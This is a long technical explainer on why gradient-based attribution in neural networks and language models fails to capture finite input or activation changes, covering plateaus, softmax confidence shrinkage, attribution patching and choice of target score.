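# When gradient attribution misses the effect of a finite input change

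## What a gradient measures and what a finite change measures

Gradient attribution methods explain a neural network's output by giving each input a score based on the slope of the output with respect to that input, meaning how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. The scores take little compute, because a single backward pass through the network (the computation also used in training) gives the slope for every input at once. But they can badly misjudge importance, because an input whose removal would overturn the output may have a slope near zero and so be ranked as irrelevant.

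A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or word fragments. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a function of a sequence of embeddings, one vector per token. The model's layers transform these vectors, and the last layer produces a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Explaining the model's output requires a target score $f$, a single number such as the logit, probability or log-probability of a particular next token. Attribution then scores each input token, or each component inside the model, for its contribution to $f$.

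Words are discrete, but their embeddings consist of real numbers, so $f$ has derivatives with respect to the embeddings and gradient methods can be applied to text. These derivatives describe the effect of infinitesimal changes, but no other word is infinitesimally different from "John". Deleting or swapping a word always changes its embedding by a finite amount.

### Slope, estimate and actual change

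Let $x$ be the inputs and $d$ a change to them. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$. A token has one partial derivative for each coordinate of its embedding, often thousands. Ferrando and colleagues give two common ways to reduce these to one number. The first takes the length of the gradient vector, and the second, called gradient times input, takes its dot product with the embedding.

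When an input $x$ changes by $d$, the first-order estimate of the change in output is $d\cdot\nabla f(x)$. The finite change is $f(x+d)-f(x)$, which requires running the model again at $x+d$. Gradient times input is also a first-order estimate. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that it approximates how the output would change if the input went to zero. With $d=-x$, the estimate is $-x\cdot\nabla f(x)$, so $x\cdot\nabla f(x)$ approximates $f(x)-f(0)$. The zero vector is therefore the baseline, the input that represents "feature absent", whether or not the user chose it.

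An exact identity connects the two quantities:

$$f(x+d)-f(x)=\int_0^1 d\cdot\nabla f(x+td)\,dt$$

The finite change is the step times the *average* slope along the way, while the first-order estimate is the step times the slope *at the start*. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and measures the drop, in just this form. If the slope is constant, estimate and change agree for steps of any size. Otherwise everything depends on how typical the starting slope is. (Integrated gradients averages slopes on purpose, along a path from a baseline.)

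Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$ to show how untypical the slope at a single point can be. The function rises steeply from 0 at $x=0$, then levels off just below 1. Its slope at $x=1$ is $5e^{-5}\approx 0.034$, so multiplying the slope by the step gives an estimated change of about 0.034 in the size of the output when $x$ moves to 0. The actual change is 0.993.

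| Step from $x=1$ | First-order estimate | Finite change | Finite change ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.00034 | −0.00035 | 1.03 |
| −0.1 | −0.0034 | −0.0044 | 1.3 |
| −0.5 | −0.017 | −0.075 | 4.5 |
| −1 | −0.034 | −0.993 | 29 |
| +1 | +0.034 | +0.0067 | 0.2 |

For a step of 0.01, the estimate is off by about three percent. For the step that removes the input, it is too small by a factor of 29, because 92 percent of the rise happens between 0 and 0.5, which the slope at 1 barely reflects. For a step of the same length in the other direction, the estimate is five times too large.

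### Three ways to have a zero gradient

The example above is a **plateau**, where the output has already changed in response to the input and has stopped changing. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives a version with a slope of exactly zero, which it credits to earlier work: $F(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, with a baseline of 0. ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The output goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but the gradient at the input is 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) turned this failure into a formal requirement called Sensitivity, which plain gradients violate: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

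Higher derivatives help little on a plateau. For the ReLU version, they are all zero. For $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, the second-order term moves the estimate for removal in the right direction, but only from −0.034 to −0.118. The Taylor expansion needs terms up to fifth order to capture more than half of the true change.

Changing one input by a finite amount can also fail to reveal its contribution to the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to 0 lowers it. A question about the effect of changing one input therefore needs to specify what happens to the other inputs.

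The gradient is zero at a **stationary point** whether or not the function is flat around it. For example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ has partial derivatives $x_2$ and $x_1$, which are both zero at $(0,0)$. Moving either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but moving both to 1 raises it to 1. The second derivatives account for the entire change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it, so the second-order term $\tfrac12 d^\top Hd$ is exactly 1 for the step $d=(1,1)$. A correction that used only the diagonal, which holds each input's own curvature, would still give zero because the effect comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

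The remaining case is a **threshold not yet crossed**. At $x=0$, every derivative of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ is zero because the function is constant around that point. These derivatives therefore give no information about the output's rise to 3 when $x$ increases to 5. The derivative at $x=5$ is 1, so it does show that the input matters, but multiplying it by the whole step gives a change of 5 rather than 3.

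The threshold and the ReLU plateau are both constant near the current input, so local derivatives cannot distinguish them. They differ in where the slope lies. On the plateau, the slope is between the input and the baseline, so a comparison with "feature absent" detects it. Below the threshold, the slope is on the other side of the input, away from the baseline. If the baseline is 0 and the input is already 0, there is nothing to remove, and only a comparison with some larger value reveals the effect. An input can also have influence when the unit it feeds is inactive. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) give a two-input network that outputs 0.1 when both inputs are −1 and 0.5 when both are at their reference value of 0. A ReLU between the inputs and the output is inactive at $(-1,-1)$, so both gradients there are zero, even though switching off that ReLU lowered the output from 0.5 to 0.1.

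### Steep slopes that lead nowhere

Gradient attribution can also overstate the effect of a finite change. In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, which outputs zero until its input exceeds 10. At an input of $10+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ small and positive, the slope is 1, so gradient times input assigns the input an attribution of $10+\varepsilon$. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by only $\varepsilon$, because the slope is zero over the rest of the distance.

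*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) gives a similar example from a trained network, a photograph that the image classifier Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions left the label unchanged and raised the score slightly, to 0.9966. This is a single image chosen as an illustration, but the researchers report that gradients often failed to highlight the relevant pixels in other images too.

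### The derivative is right; the question is different

The gradient is a correct derivative in each of these examples. At $x=1$, the slope of $1-e^{-5x}$ is 0.034, as the first row of the table confirms. The mistake is to interpret that slope as the effect of a finite change in the input.

Ancona and colleagues use a linear model to separate the two questions. Capital after ten years is $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, which correctly shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000, so the ranking is reversed. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient scores local attribution and the contributions to final capital global attribution, where "global"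 means relative to a baseline.

In a linear model, multiplying the slope by the size of the change gives the exact effect of that change. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a regression experiment in which plain gradients, which omit this factor, gave three features with linear effects a score of about one regardless of how much each contributed to the prediction. The multiplication doesn't help on a plateau, because the slope there doesn't represent how the function behaves over the whole change. Multiplying that slope by the correct step gives the −0.034 shown in the table.

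Early work mostly addressed the local question. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined an explanation as the gradient of a class probability. One application was drug discovery, where chemists want to know which modification would improve a compound. They noted in passing that the explanation becomes a zero vector wherever the probability is flat. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers with the saliency map, which colours each pixel by the magnitude of its derivative. They justified it as a linear approximation "in the neighbourhood of" the image, and the maps could roughly locate objects without any training for that task. Gradient times input followed, at first to produce sharper maps. By 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues were warning that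 inactive ReLUs and saturated gates in recurrent networks still carry information even though their gradients are near zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues checked how common saturation is in Inception by scaling thirty random images from black to full brightness and recording the score of the top class. The score flattened for every image, usually at about a fifth of full brightness. The final softmax partly explains this, since its derivative shrinks as the model grows confident, but the scores before the softmax and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too. They guessed that training itself causes the flattening, because the gradient of an important feature shrinks once the network has learned the feature well. If so, we shouldn't expect better training to fix it. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) demonstrates the problem more cleanly, on a much smaller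 scale, using recurrent networks with hand-set weights so that attributions can be compared with the correct explanation. At the highest saturation setting, gradient times input gave every input symbol a score of zero.

### Patching: the same two quantities inside a model

Researchers who study the internals of language models face the same choice between slope and finite change, but they alter an internal activation instead of the input. Activation patching makes a finite change. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates it with two prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The target score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Researchers run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then run the corrupted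 prompt again, replace a single activation with its value from the clean run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the target score rises substantially, that activation carried the information that mattered for the answer.

The swap can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component $n$ in that direction, with $\mathcal M$ for the model and $\mathcal L$ for the target score computed from its logits:

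$$I(n)=\mathcal L\big(\mathcal M(x^{\text{clean}}\mid \mathrm{do}(n\leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big)-\mathcal L\big(\mathcal M(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

The "do" marks the overwriting, and $x^{\text{noise}}$ is the corrupted prompt. Attribution patching is the first-order estimate of $I(n)$:

$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x^{\text{noise}})-n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(\mathcal M(x^{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}$$

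An estimate can be worth accepting because it takes much less computation than measuring each effect directly. Activation patching needs one forward pass per component, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

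The direction of the swap determines where the gradient is evaluated, and therefore the error. In the exponential example, the estimate for moving from $x=1$ to 0 is 29 times too small. The slope at $x=0$ is 5, so the estimate for moving from 0 to 1 is 5, about five times the true change of 0.993. The size of the swap also matters. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for the residual stream, the running sum that holds everything the model has computed so far at a position.

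Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, then check each component with activation patching, starting from the largest estimate. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but an underestimate can push an important component so far down the list that the check may never reach it. Near-zero gradients therefore do more damage here than inflated ones. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) says that broad searches in large language models work this way in practice, with a screen that takes little compute followed by direct interventions on a short list. According to the paper, users of the screen still lacked a way to tell whether the estimate for a given component was reliable and how large its error could be.

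## The gradient of a target token's log-probability

Language models are trained to raise $\log p_y$, the log-probability of the target token $y$ that comes next in the text, and attribution studies often explain the same quantity. Because a probability can't exceed 1, $\log p_y$ can't exceed 0, and its gradient with respect to the logits shrinks toward zero as $p_y$ approaches 1.

### From the logits back to the input

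Write $z_1,\dots,z_N$ for the logits of the $N$ tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax turns them into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log p_y=z_y-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to a single logit $z_i$. The first term contributes 1 if $i$ is the target and 0 otherwise. The second contributes $-e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $-p_i$. The derivative is therefore $1-p_y$ for the target's own logit and $-p_i$ for every other token. In vector form, with $e_y$ for the vector that has a 1 in the target's position and zeros elsewhere,

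$$\nabla_z\log p_y=e_y-p$$

At $p_y=0.9$, a small rise in the target's logit raises the log-probability by a tenth as much. At $p_y=0.999$, it raises it by a thousandth as much. The other entries of the vector can't make up for this, because the rivals' probabilities only add up to $1-p_y$. The squares of nonnegative numbers never sum to more than the square of their sum, so

$$\|e_y-p\|=\sqrt{(1-p_y)^2+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i^2}\;\le\;\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$$

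*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound and a lower bound of $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}\,(1-p_y)$, which is practically $1-p_y$ for a large vocabulary. The gradient's length is therefore between 1 and 1.41 times the total probability the model gives to other tokens.

The logits come from the last hidden state $h$ through the unembedding matrix $W$, which has one row $w_i$ per token: $z=Wh$. One more application of the chain rule gives

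$$\nabla_h\log p_y=W^\top(e_y-p)=w_y-\sum_i p_i w_i$$

The gradient of the target token's log-probability with respect to the final hidden state is the target's row of the unembedding matrix, $w_y$, minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. When the model gives the target a probability near 1, that average is close to $w_y$, so the gradient is close to zero.

For anything earlier in the network, let $x$ stand for the input embeddings or the hidden states at some layer, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to $x$. Then

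$$\nabla_x\log p_y=J^\top(e_y-p),\qquad \|\nabla_x\log p_y\|\le\sqrt2\,\|J\|\,(1-p_y)$$

where $\|J\|$ is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. Unless the logits become more sensitive to $x$ as fast as confidence grows, the gradient vanishes at every layer.

Yang and colleagues also extend their lower bound back through the layers, but that step fails for an ordinary language model. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so $W^\top$ sends many nonzero vectors to zero, and the gradient at $h$ can vanish even when the model is unsure. Even so, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes answers through the log-probabilities of their tokens, the size of the gradient was roughly proportional to $1-p_y$. They measured the gradient with respect to the model's weights rather than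 its inputs, but both kinds of gradient pass back through the same vector $e_y-p$. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives the same factor for this kind of training.

Rewriting the score in terms of log-odds separates the effect of confidence from everything else. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), which switched to log-odds because several image crops had very high probabilities, spells out the identity

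$$m=\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}=z_y-\log\sum_{i\neq y}e^{z_i}$$

The margin $m$ is the amount by which the target's logit exceeds the pooled logits of its rivals. Since $\log p_y=-\log(1+e^{-m})$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x\log p_y=(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x m$$

The factor $1-p_y$ is the same for every input token in a prediction, so it shrinks all their scores proportionally and can't change their order. If a decisive word scores below an irrelevant one for the same prediction, the cause is $\nabla_x m$. The factor does change the size of the scores, which matters when researchers average them over prompts or apply a fixed threshold. With equal margin gradients, a prompt with $p_y=0.5$ counts about 11,000 times as much in an average as a prompt with a margin of 10.

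### The curvature fades as well

If the slope is nearly zero, a natural next step is to look at the second derivative. Differentiating $e_y-p$ once more gives

$$\nabla_z^2\log p_y=-\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a change $v$ in the logits, $v^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)v$ is the variance of the individual changes $v_i$, with each token weighted by its probability. When one token holds nearly all the weight, there is hardly any variance. The eigenvalues of $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ are nonnegative and sum to $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is at most $1-p_y^2$ and therefore at most $2(1-p_y)$. No direction can have more curvature than that.

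The Hessian with respect to earlier states has an extra term, because the logits themselves can curve:

$$\nabla_x^2\log p_y=-J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J+\sum_i(e_y-p)_i\,\nabla_x^2z_i$$

The entries of $e_y-p$ have absolute values that sum to $2(1-p_y)$. So if $\|J\|$ is at most $A$ and no logit's own Hessian has a norm above $B$,

$$\|\nabla_x^2\log p_y\|\le 2(1-p_y)(A^2+B)$$

Both terms shrink in proportion to $1-p_y$, just as the gradient does. The bound depends on $A$ and $B$ staying moderate, so it is of little use for a network whose logits change sharply over short distances.

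In a ReLU network the logits are linear around almost every input, so the second term disappears. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derived the remaining term in closed form for the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$ when $y$ is the correct label. They proved that if the model is confident and a large number of other classes share the remaining probability equally, the Hessian is approximately rank one, with its leading eigenvector along the gradient. Adding the Hessian term then barely changes which inputs look important. They compared first-order and second-order maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, after scaling both to the same length, and found that the maps agreed closely at high confidence and differed clearly at low confidence. The equal-sharing condition fits language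 models poorly, because their remaining probability often goes to a few tokens, but the shrinkage doesn't depend on that condition.

### A margin of ten

Take a vocabulary of two tokens with logits 10 and 0. The margin is $m=10$, and the score and its derivatives with respect to $m$ are

$$f(m)=-\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad f'(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}=1-p_y,\qquad f''(m)=-p_y(1-p_y)$$

At $m=10$, the target's probability is 0.99995. The slope is 0.000045 and the second derivative is $-0.000045$.

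Suppose deleting a word from the prompt lowers the margin by 12, to −2. The model switches to the other token, and the target's probability falls to 0.12. The log-probability becomes $-\log(1+e^2)$, a change of −2.127. The first-order estimate is $-12\times0.000045$, or about −0.0005, which is too small in magnitude by a factor of roughly 3,900.

| Change in margin | New $p_y$ | First-order estimate | With second-order term | Actual change |
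|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9999 | −0.000045 | −0.000068 | −0.000078 |
| −5 | 0.993 | −0.00023 | −0.00079 | −0.0067 |
| −10 | 0.5 | −0.00045 | −0.0027 | −0.693 |
| −12 | 0.12 | −0.00054 | −0.0038 | −2.127 |

While the model is confident, the slope grows by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit that the margin falls, so the first-order estimate is already poor for a change of one unit. For a change of −12, adding the second-order term makes the estimate seven times larger, but the estimate still misses 99.8 percent of the effect.

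For the reverse change, the first-order estimate is too large. At a margin of −2 the slope is 0.88, so the estimate for a rise of 12 is 10.6, five times the true change. The two directions of activation patching differ in the same way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls a swap into the clean run noising and a swap into the corrupted run denoising. With log-probability as the target score, a first-order estimate of noising uses a slope near zero if the model answers the clean prompt confidently, while an estimate of denoising uses a steep slope if the corrupted prompt makes the target unlikely.

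This error is easy to avoid. If the margin responds linearly to the change, its gradient correctly predicts the drop of 12, and applying $f$ to the new margin gives exactly −2.127 without another run of the model. Any error in the predicted margin remains, and it can be large for a real network.

### When the derivative is exactly zero

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, state the problem in general form. Their target score is $f(x)=\log P(x_T\mid x_{<T})$, the log-probability of the token at position $T$ given the tokens before it, and $x$ contains the input embeddings or hidden states. For some coordinate $i$, it is possible that

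$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}=0\quad\text{but}\quad f(x+\epsilon e_i)\neq f(x)\ \text{ for some }\epsilon>0$$

where $e_i$ is a unit step along that coordinate. The statement is correct, but it is a weak one. It requires only that $f$ does not stay constant as $x_i$ increases from its current value, and it gives no indication of how often this happens in a language model or how large the missed effects are.

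Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with the softplus function, $\log(1+\exp(w^\top x+b))$, which they present as a smooth activation function. It is nearly flat when $w^\top x+b$ is far below zero. Setting $w^\top x+b=-m$ gives $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the negative of the two-token log-probability, so the same numbers apply. When $w^\top x+b=-10$, the slope is 0.000045, and increasing $w^\top x+b$ by 12 raises the function by 2.127.

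However, the slope of softplus is never exactly zero, and neither is the factor $1-p_y$ for finite logits, so a log-probability has an exactly zero derivative only where the margin does. This can happen with just three tokens. Let the hidden state be a single number $h$, with an unembedding weight of 0 for the target and weights of 1 and −1 for the other two tokens. At $h=0$ all three tokens have probability 1/3. The weights of the two non-target tokens cancel in the average, so the gradient $w_y-\sum_i p_iw_i$ is zero. Moving $h$ to 1 raises one non-target token's exponentiated logit more than it lowers the other's, and the target's log-probability falls by 0.309. The second derivative at $h=0$ is −2/3, which predicts a fall of 0.333. The Hessian works well here because $h=0$ is a stationary point rather than part of a plateau.

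Pramanik and colleagues attribute the missed influence to "higher orders", which motivates the curvature term in their attribution method. They invoke Taylor's theorem in a form that is exact for a step $d$ of any size:

$$f(x+d)-f(x)=d\cdot\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,d^\top H(\xi)\,d$$

The Hessian $H(\xi)$ is evaluated at an unknown point $\xi$ between $x$ and $x+d$. In the two-token example with a step of −12, solving for $\xi$ gives a margin of 3.46, where the curvature is 650 times the curvature at the starting margin of 10. The formula therefore no longer accounts for the whole change if we replace $H(\xi)$ with the Hessian at the starting point.

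### What each target score hides

Since the confidence factor comes from the logarithm and the softmax, other target scores avoid it. Each has a blind spot of its own.

| Target score | Gradient with respect to the logits | Flat in the logits when | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit $z_y$ | $e_y$ | never | whether the other logits moved too |
| Logit difference $z_y-z_r$ | $e_y-e_r$ | never | gains by any third token |
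| Probability $p_y$ | $p_y(e_y-p)$ | $p_y$ is near 0 or 1 | changes in very likely and very unlikely tokens |
| Log-probability $\log p_y$ | $e_y-p$ | $p_y$ is near 1 | a shrinking lead while the model is still confident |
| Log-odds $m$ | $(e_y-p)/(1-p_y)$ | never | rivals that are negligible now |

A token's probability changes little with its logit when the probability is near 0 or 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how Llama 2 suppresses a word that the prompt forbids, gives the example of a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. With all other logits fixed, the token's logit has to rise by 9.22, but its probability rises by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by only 0.01. When a token falls from 1% to 0.00001%, its probability also changes by less than one percentage point, but its log-probability drops by about 11.5. *Forbidden Facts* therefore measures effects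 in log-odds, which rise by exactly $c$ when the token's logit rises by $c$ and the others are fixed.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models handle multiple-choice questions, points out that logits can reveal a component that demotes an answer option. After the softmax, a demoted option and an average one can both have probabilities near zero. The paper also lists advantages of probabilities, which make models with different logit scales comparable and separate changes specific to the answer tokens from shifts of the entire vocabulary.

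The gradient of a single *logit* can't distinguish an input that favors the target token from one that raises all logits equally. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, add the same amount $t$, which may depend on the input, to every logit. The factor $e^t$ cancels in the softmax, so no probability changes, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $t$. An input can therefore receive a large attribution even if it has no influence on the prediction, and two networks with identical output probabilities can produce different explanations.

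*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds the same shift to every logit of the image classifier VGG19. For each image, the shift is 10 times the sum of the activations in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer. The output probabilities stay the same. But Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from gradients at a late layer, highlights the upper left corner when it explains a logit, whether the target is a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps based on probabilities do not change. The manipulation was deliberate, so it doesn't establish how large common shifts are in normally trained networks. The usual training loss doesn't penalize them, though, because it depends only on the probabilities.

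Lerma and Lucas suggest that logits may work better than probabilities for Grad-CAM and similar methods, which suffer from vanishing gradients. They also tried log-probability, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps looked almost the same as those for probability. This is because, at a fixed input, the gradient of $\log p_y$ is the gradient of $p_y$ divided by $p_y$, and dividing a whole heatmap by one number doesn't change its pattern. The heatmaps did differ for a variant that combines gradients from several inputs, across which $p_y$ varies.

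A *logit difference* cancels any shift common to both logits and avoids the flat ends, where the gradient is close to zero. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that it equals the log-odds between the two tokens. It suits prompts with two natural answers, such as "Mary" and "John". But if a change to the prompt makes a third name the most likely token and lowers both of these logits equally, the difference stays the same.

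The target's *log-odds* against the rest of the vocabulary depend on every rival token, but their gradient weights each rival by its current share of the non-target probability. Suppose the target has a logit of 10, its main rival 3 and a third token −4. If replacing a name in the input raises only the third token's logit, by 15, the target's log-odds fall by 8.0. The first-order estimate is a fall of 0.014, because the third token had only a thousandth of the rivals' probability before the change. The difference between the target's logit and the third token's would fall by the full 15, but a researcher has to know in advance which rival to choose.

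The choice of target score also affects activation patching, which doesn't need gradients. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the outputs of the feedforward layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and scored each intervention by both probability and logit difference. Probability placed much more emphasis on the last token of the subject. The paper's ratio for that emphasis was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference when prompts were corrupted by swapping tokens, and 1.74 and 0.77 when they were corrupted with random noise. A mismatch between a gradient estimate and a patching result therefore means little unless both use the same score.

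### Flat scores in a 2016 language model

Sundararajan and colleagues found flat scores in a language model in 2016, in the same paper as their image experiments. They took 20 random passages from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and gave the first ten words of each to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They multiplied the word embeddings by a factor that ran from 0 to 1 and used the probability of the next word as the target score. In almost every passage, this probability started near zero, varied at intermediate factors and was flat by the time the factor reached 1.

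In one example, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, and no word scored above 0.0054. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along the scaling path, gave "more" 0.66. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the tiny gradients to saturation, but the softmax can't be the cause here. The slope of a probability with respect to the margin, or log-odds, is $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is 0.249 here, close to its maximum of 0.25. The margin must therefore have been nearly flat at this input, so using the gradient of the log-odds would not have given "more" a large score either.

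The other example has a very unlikely target, the word fragment "ual", with a probability of 0.0062. An earlier "ual" in the text was the obvious clue, yet its gradient was only 0.000047, and three other words had larger gradients. Here the choice of score does contribute to the small gradient, since log-probability would have made every gradient about 160 times larger. But the earlier "ual" would still have ranked fourth.

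This evidence comes from two hand-picked sentences and a small model that predates transformers, but it shows flatness from two separate sources. Using a different target score removes only the flatness that comes from the softmax.

### Target scores in Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compare target scores in current language models. They choose a direction $v$ in the space of the last hidden state $h$, compute the gradient of $v^\top h$ with respect to each input embedding in one backward pass, and use its length as the token's influence. The choice of $v$ determines what the scores explain:

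- **Semantic Scope** uses the target's row of the unembedding matrix, so $v^\top h$ is the target's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to $h$ alters the whole predicted distribution most. It is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W$.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $h$ itself and so explains its length. A longer $h$ scales up all logits and makes the distribution more sharply peaked.

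The Fisher matrix is the negative Hessian of the log-probability with respect to $h$. Its eigenvalues shrink as the model becomes confident, but Fisher Scope keeps only the eigenvector, which always has length 1. This removes the confidence factor from the scores, but they no longer indicate how much the distribution would change.

Liu and colleagues tested the rankings on six models with one to four billion parameters, using 1,000 passages for each of two tasks: predicting the last word of a story passage and translating German into English. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zeros and recorded the drop in the correct token's log-probability. On the story passages with the smallest LLaMA model, their summary measure of the drop was 1.32 for Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, 1.30 for Semantic Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26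 for randomly chosen tokens. Fisher Scope beat Semantic Scope by 0.01 to 0.14 in all twelve combinations of model and task, while Semantic Scope beat gradient times input in only six.

Fisher Scope does better even though it never uses the identity of the correct token, whose log-probability the test measures. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that matter most for the whole distribution also drive the specific prediction. Another possible explanation is that changes to $h$ that raise every logit by the same amount affect Semantic Scope but not Fisher Scope, because they leave the distribution unchanged. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

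A single-token score can also be too narrow when many answers are nearly equivalent. Liu and colleagues had LLaMA continue a series of two-digit numbers, and the model spread its probability over about 20 neighbouring values. Semantic Scope for the correct value, "84", highlighted only the inputs that raised the logit of "84" and did not account for the other likely values. Temperature Scope identified the inputs that determined how wide the spread was.

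The ablation test depends only on the order in which a method ranks tokens, so it can't detect how much the factor $1-p_y$ shrinks the attributions. All three scopes are also first-order methods, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They can be applied to a score that the softmax doesn't flatten, but they still use only the network's slope at a single point.

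## Where gradients go flat or cancel inside a transformer

Before a language model's final softmax over the vocabulary, its attention weights, feedforward units and normalisation layers can all have slopes near zero at the current input. A component's effects along different routes through the model can also cancel in its gradient. The term "vanishing gradient" originally meant something slightly different from either problem.

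### Vanishing with depth

The older term comes from training. By the chain rule, the derivative of a network's output with respect to an early layer is a product with one factor for every layer in between. If twenty layers each have a slope of 0.1, the product is $10^{-20}$, and training barely adjusts the early layers. Recurrent networks have the same problem with distant words in a text, because they read one word at a time and each word in between adds a factor.

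Transformers largely avoid both problems. Attention, the mechanism by which one position reads from earlier ones, connects distant words within a single layer. And each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. With $x_\ell$ for the state before layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for what the layer computes,

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+F_\ell(x_\ell),\qquad \frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_0}=(I+F'_{L-1})\cdots(I+F'_1)(I+F'_0)$$

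In the example with slopes of 0.1, each factor is now 1.1 and the product of all twenty is 6.7. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over paths, where each path goes through some layers and skips the others. Kramár and colleagues write the gradient of a component in this form. The path that skips every layer carries the component's direct effect on the output. Small slopes in the layers can't shrink or cancel this effect, but large negative slopes can cancel it.

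A gradient that vanishes with depth can still accurately reflect an input's importance. In a chain of ten linear layers with a slope of 0.1 each, the gradient is $10^{-10}$, and raising the input by 1 raises the output by exactly $10^{-10}$, so the input has almost no influence. A gradient that is flat only around a particular input can be misleading, because a larger step can leave the flat region. This can happen even in a single-layer network, and the same network can have a steep slope at another input.

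### Saturated attention

An attention head scores each position it can read by taking the dot product of that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the positions' value vectors.

Suppose one key changes and everything else stays the same. Only that key's score $s$ moves, and its weight is

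$$a=\frac{e^s}{e^s+C},\qquad \frac{da}{ds}=a(1-a)$$

where $C$ is the sum of the other exponentiated scores. This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. A head that ignores a position has a slope near zero there, and so does a head that attends to almost nothing else.

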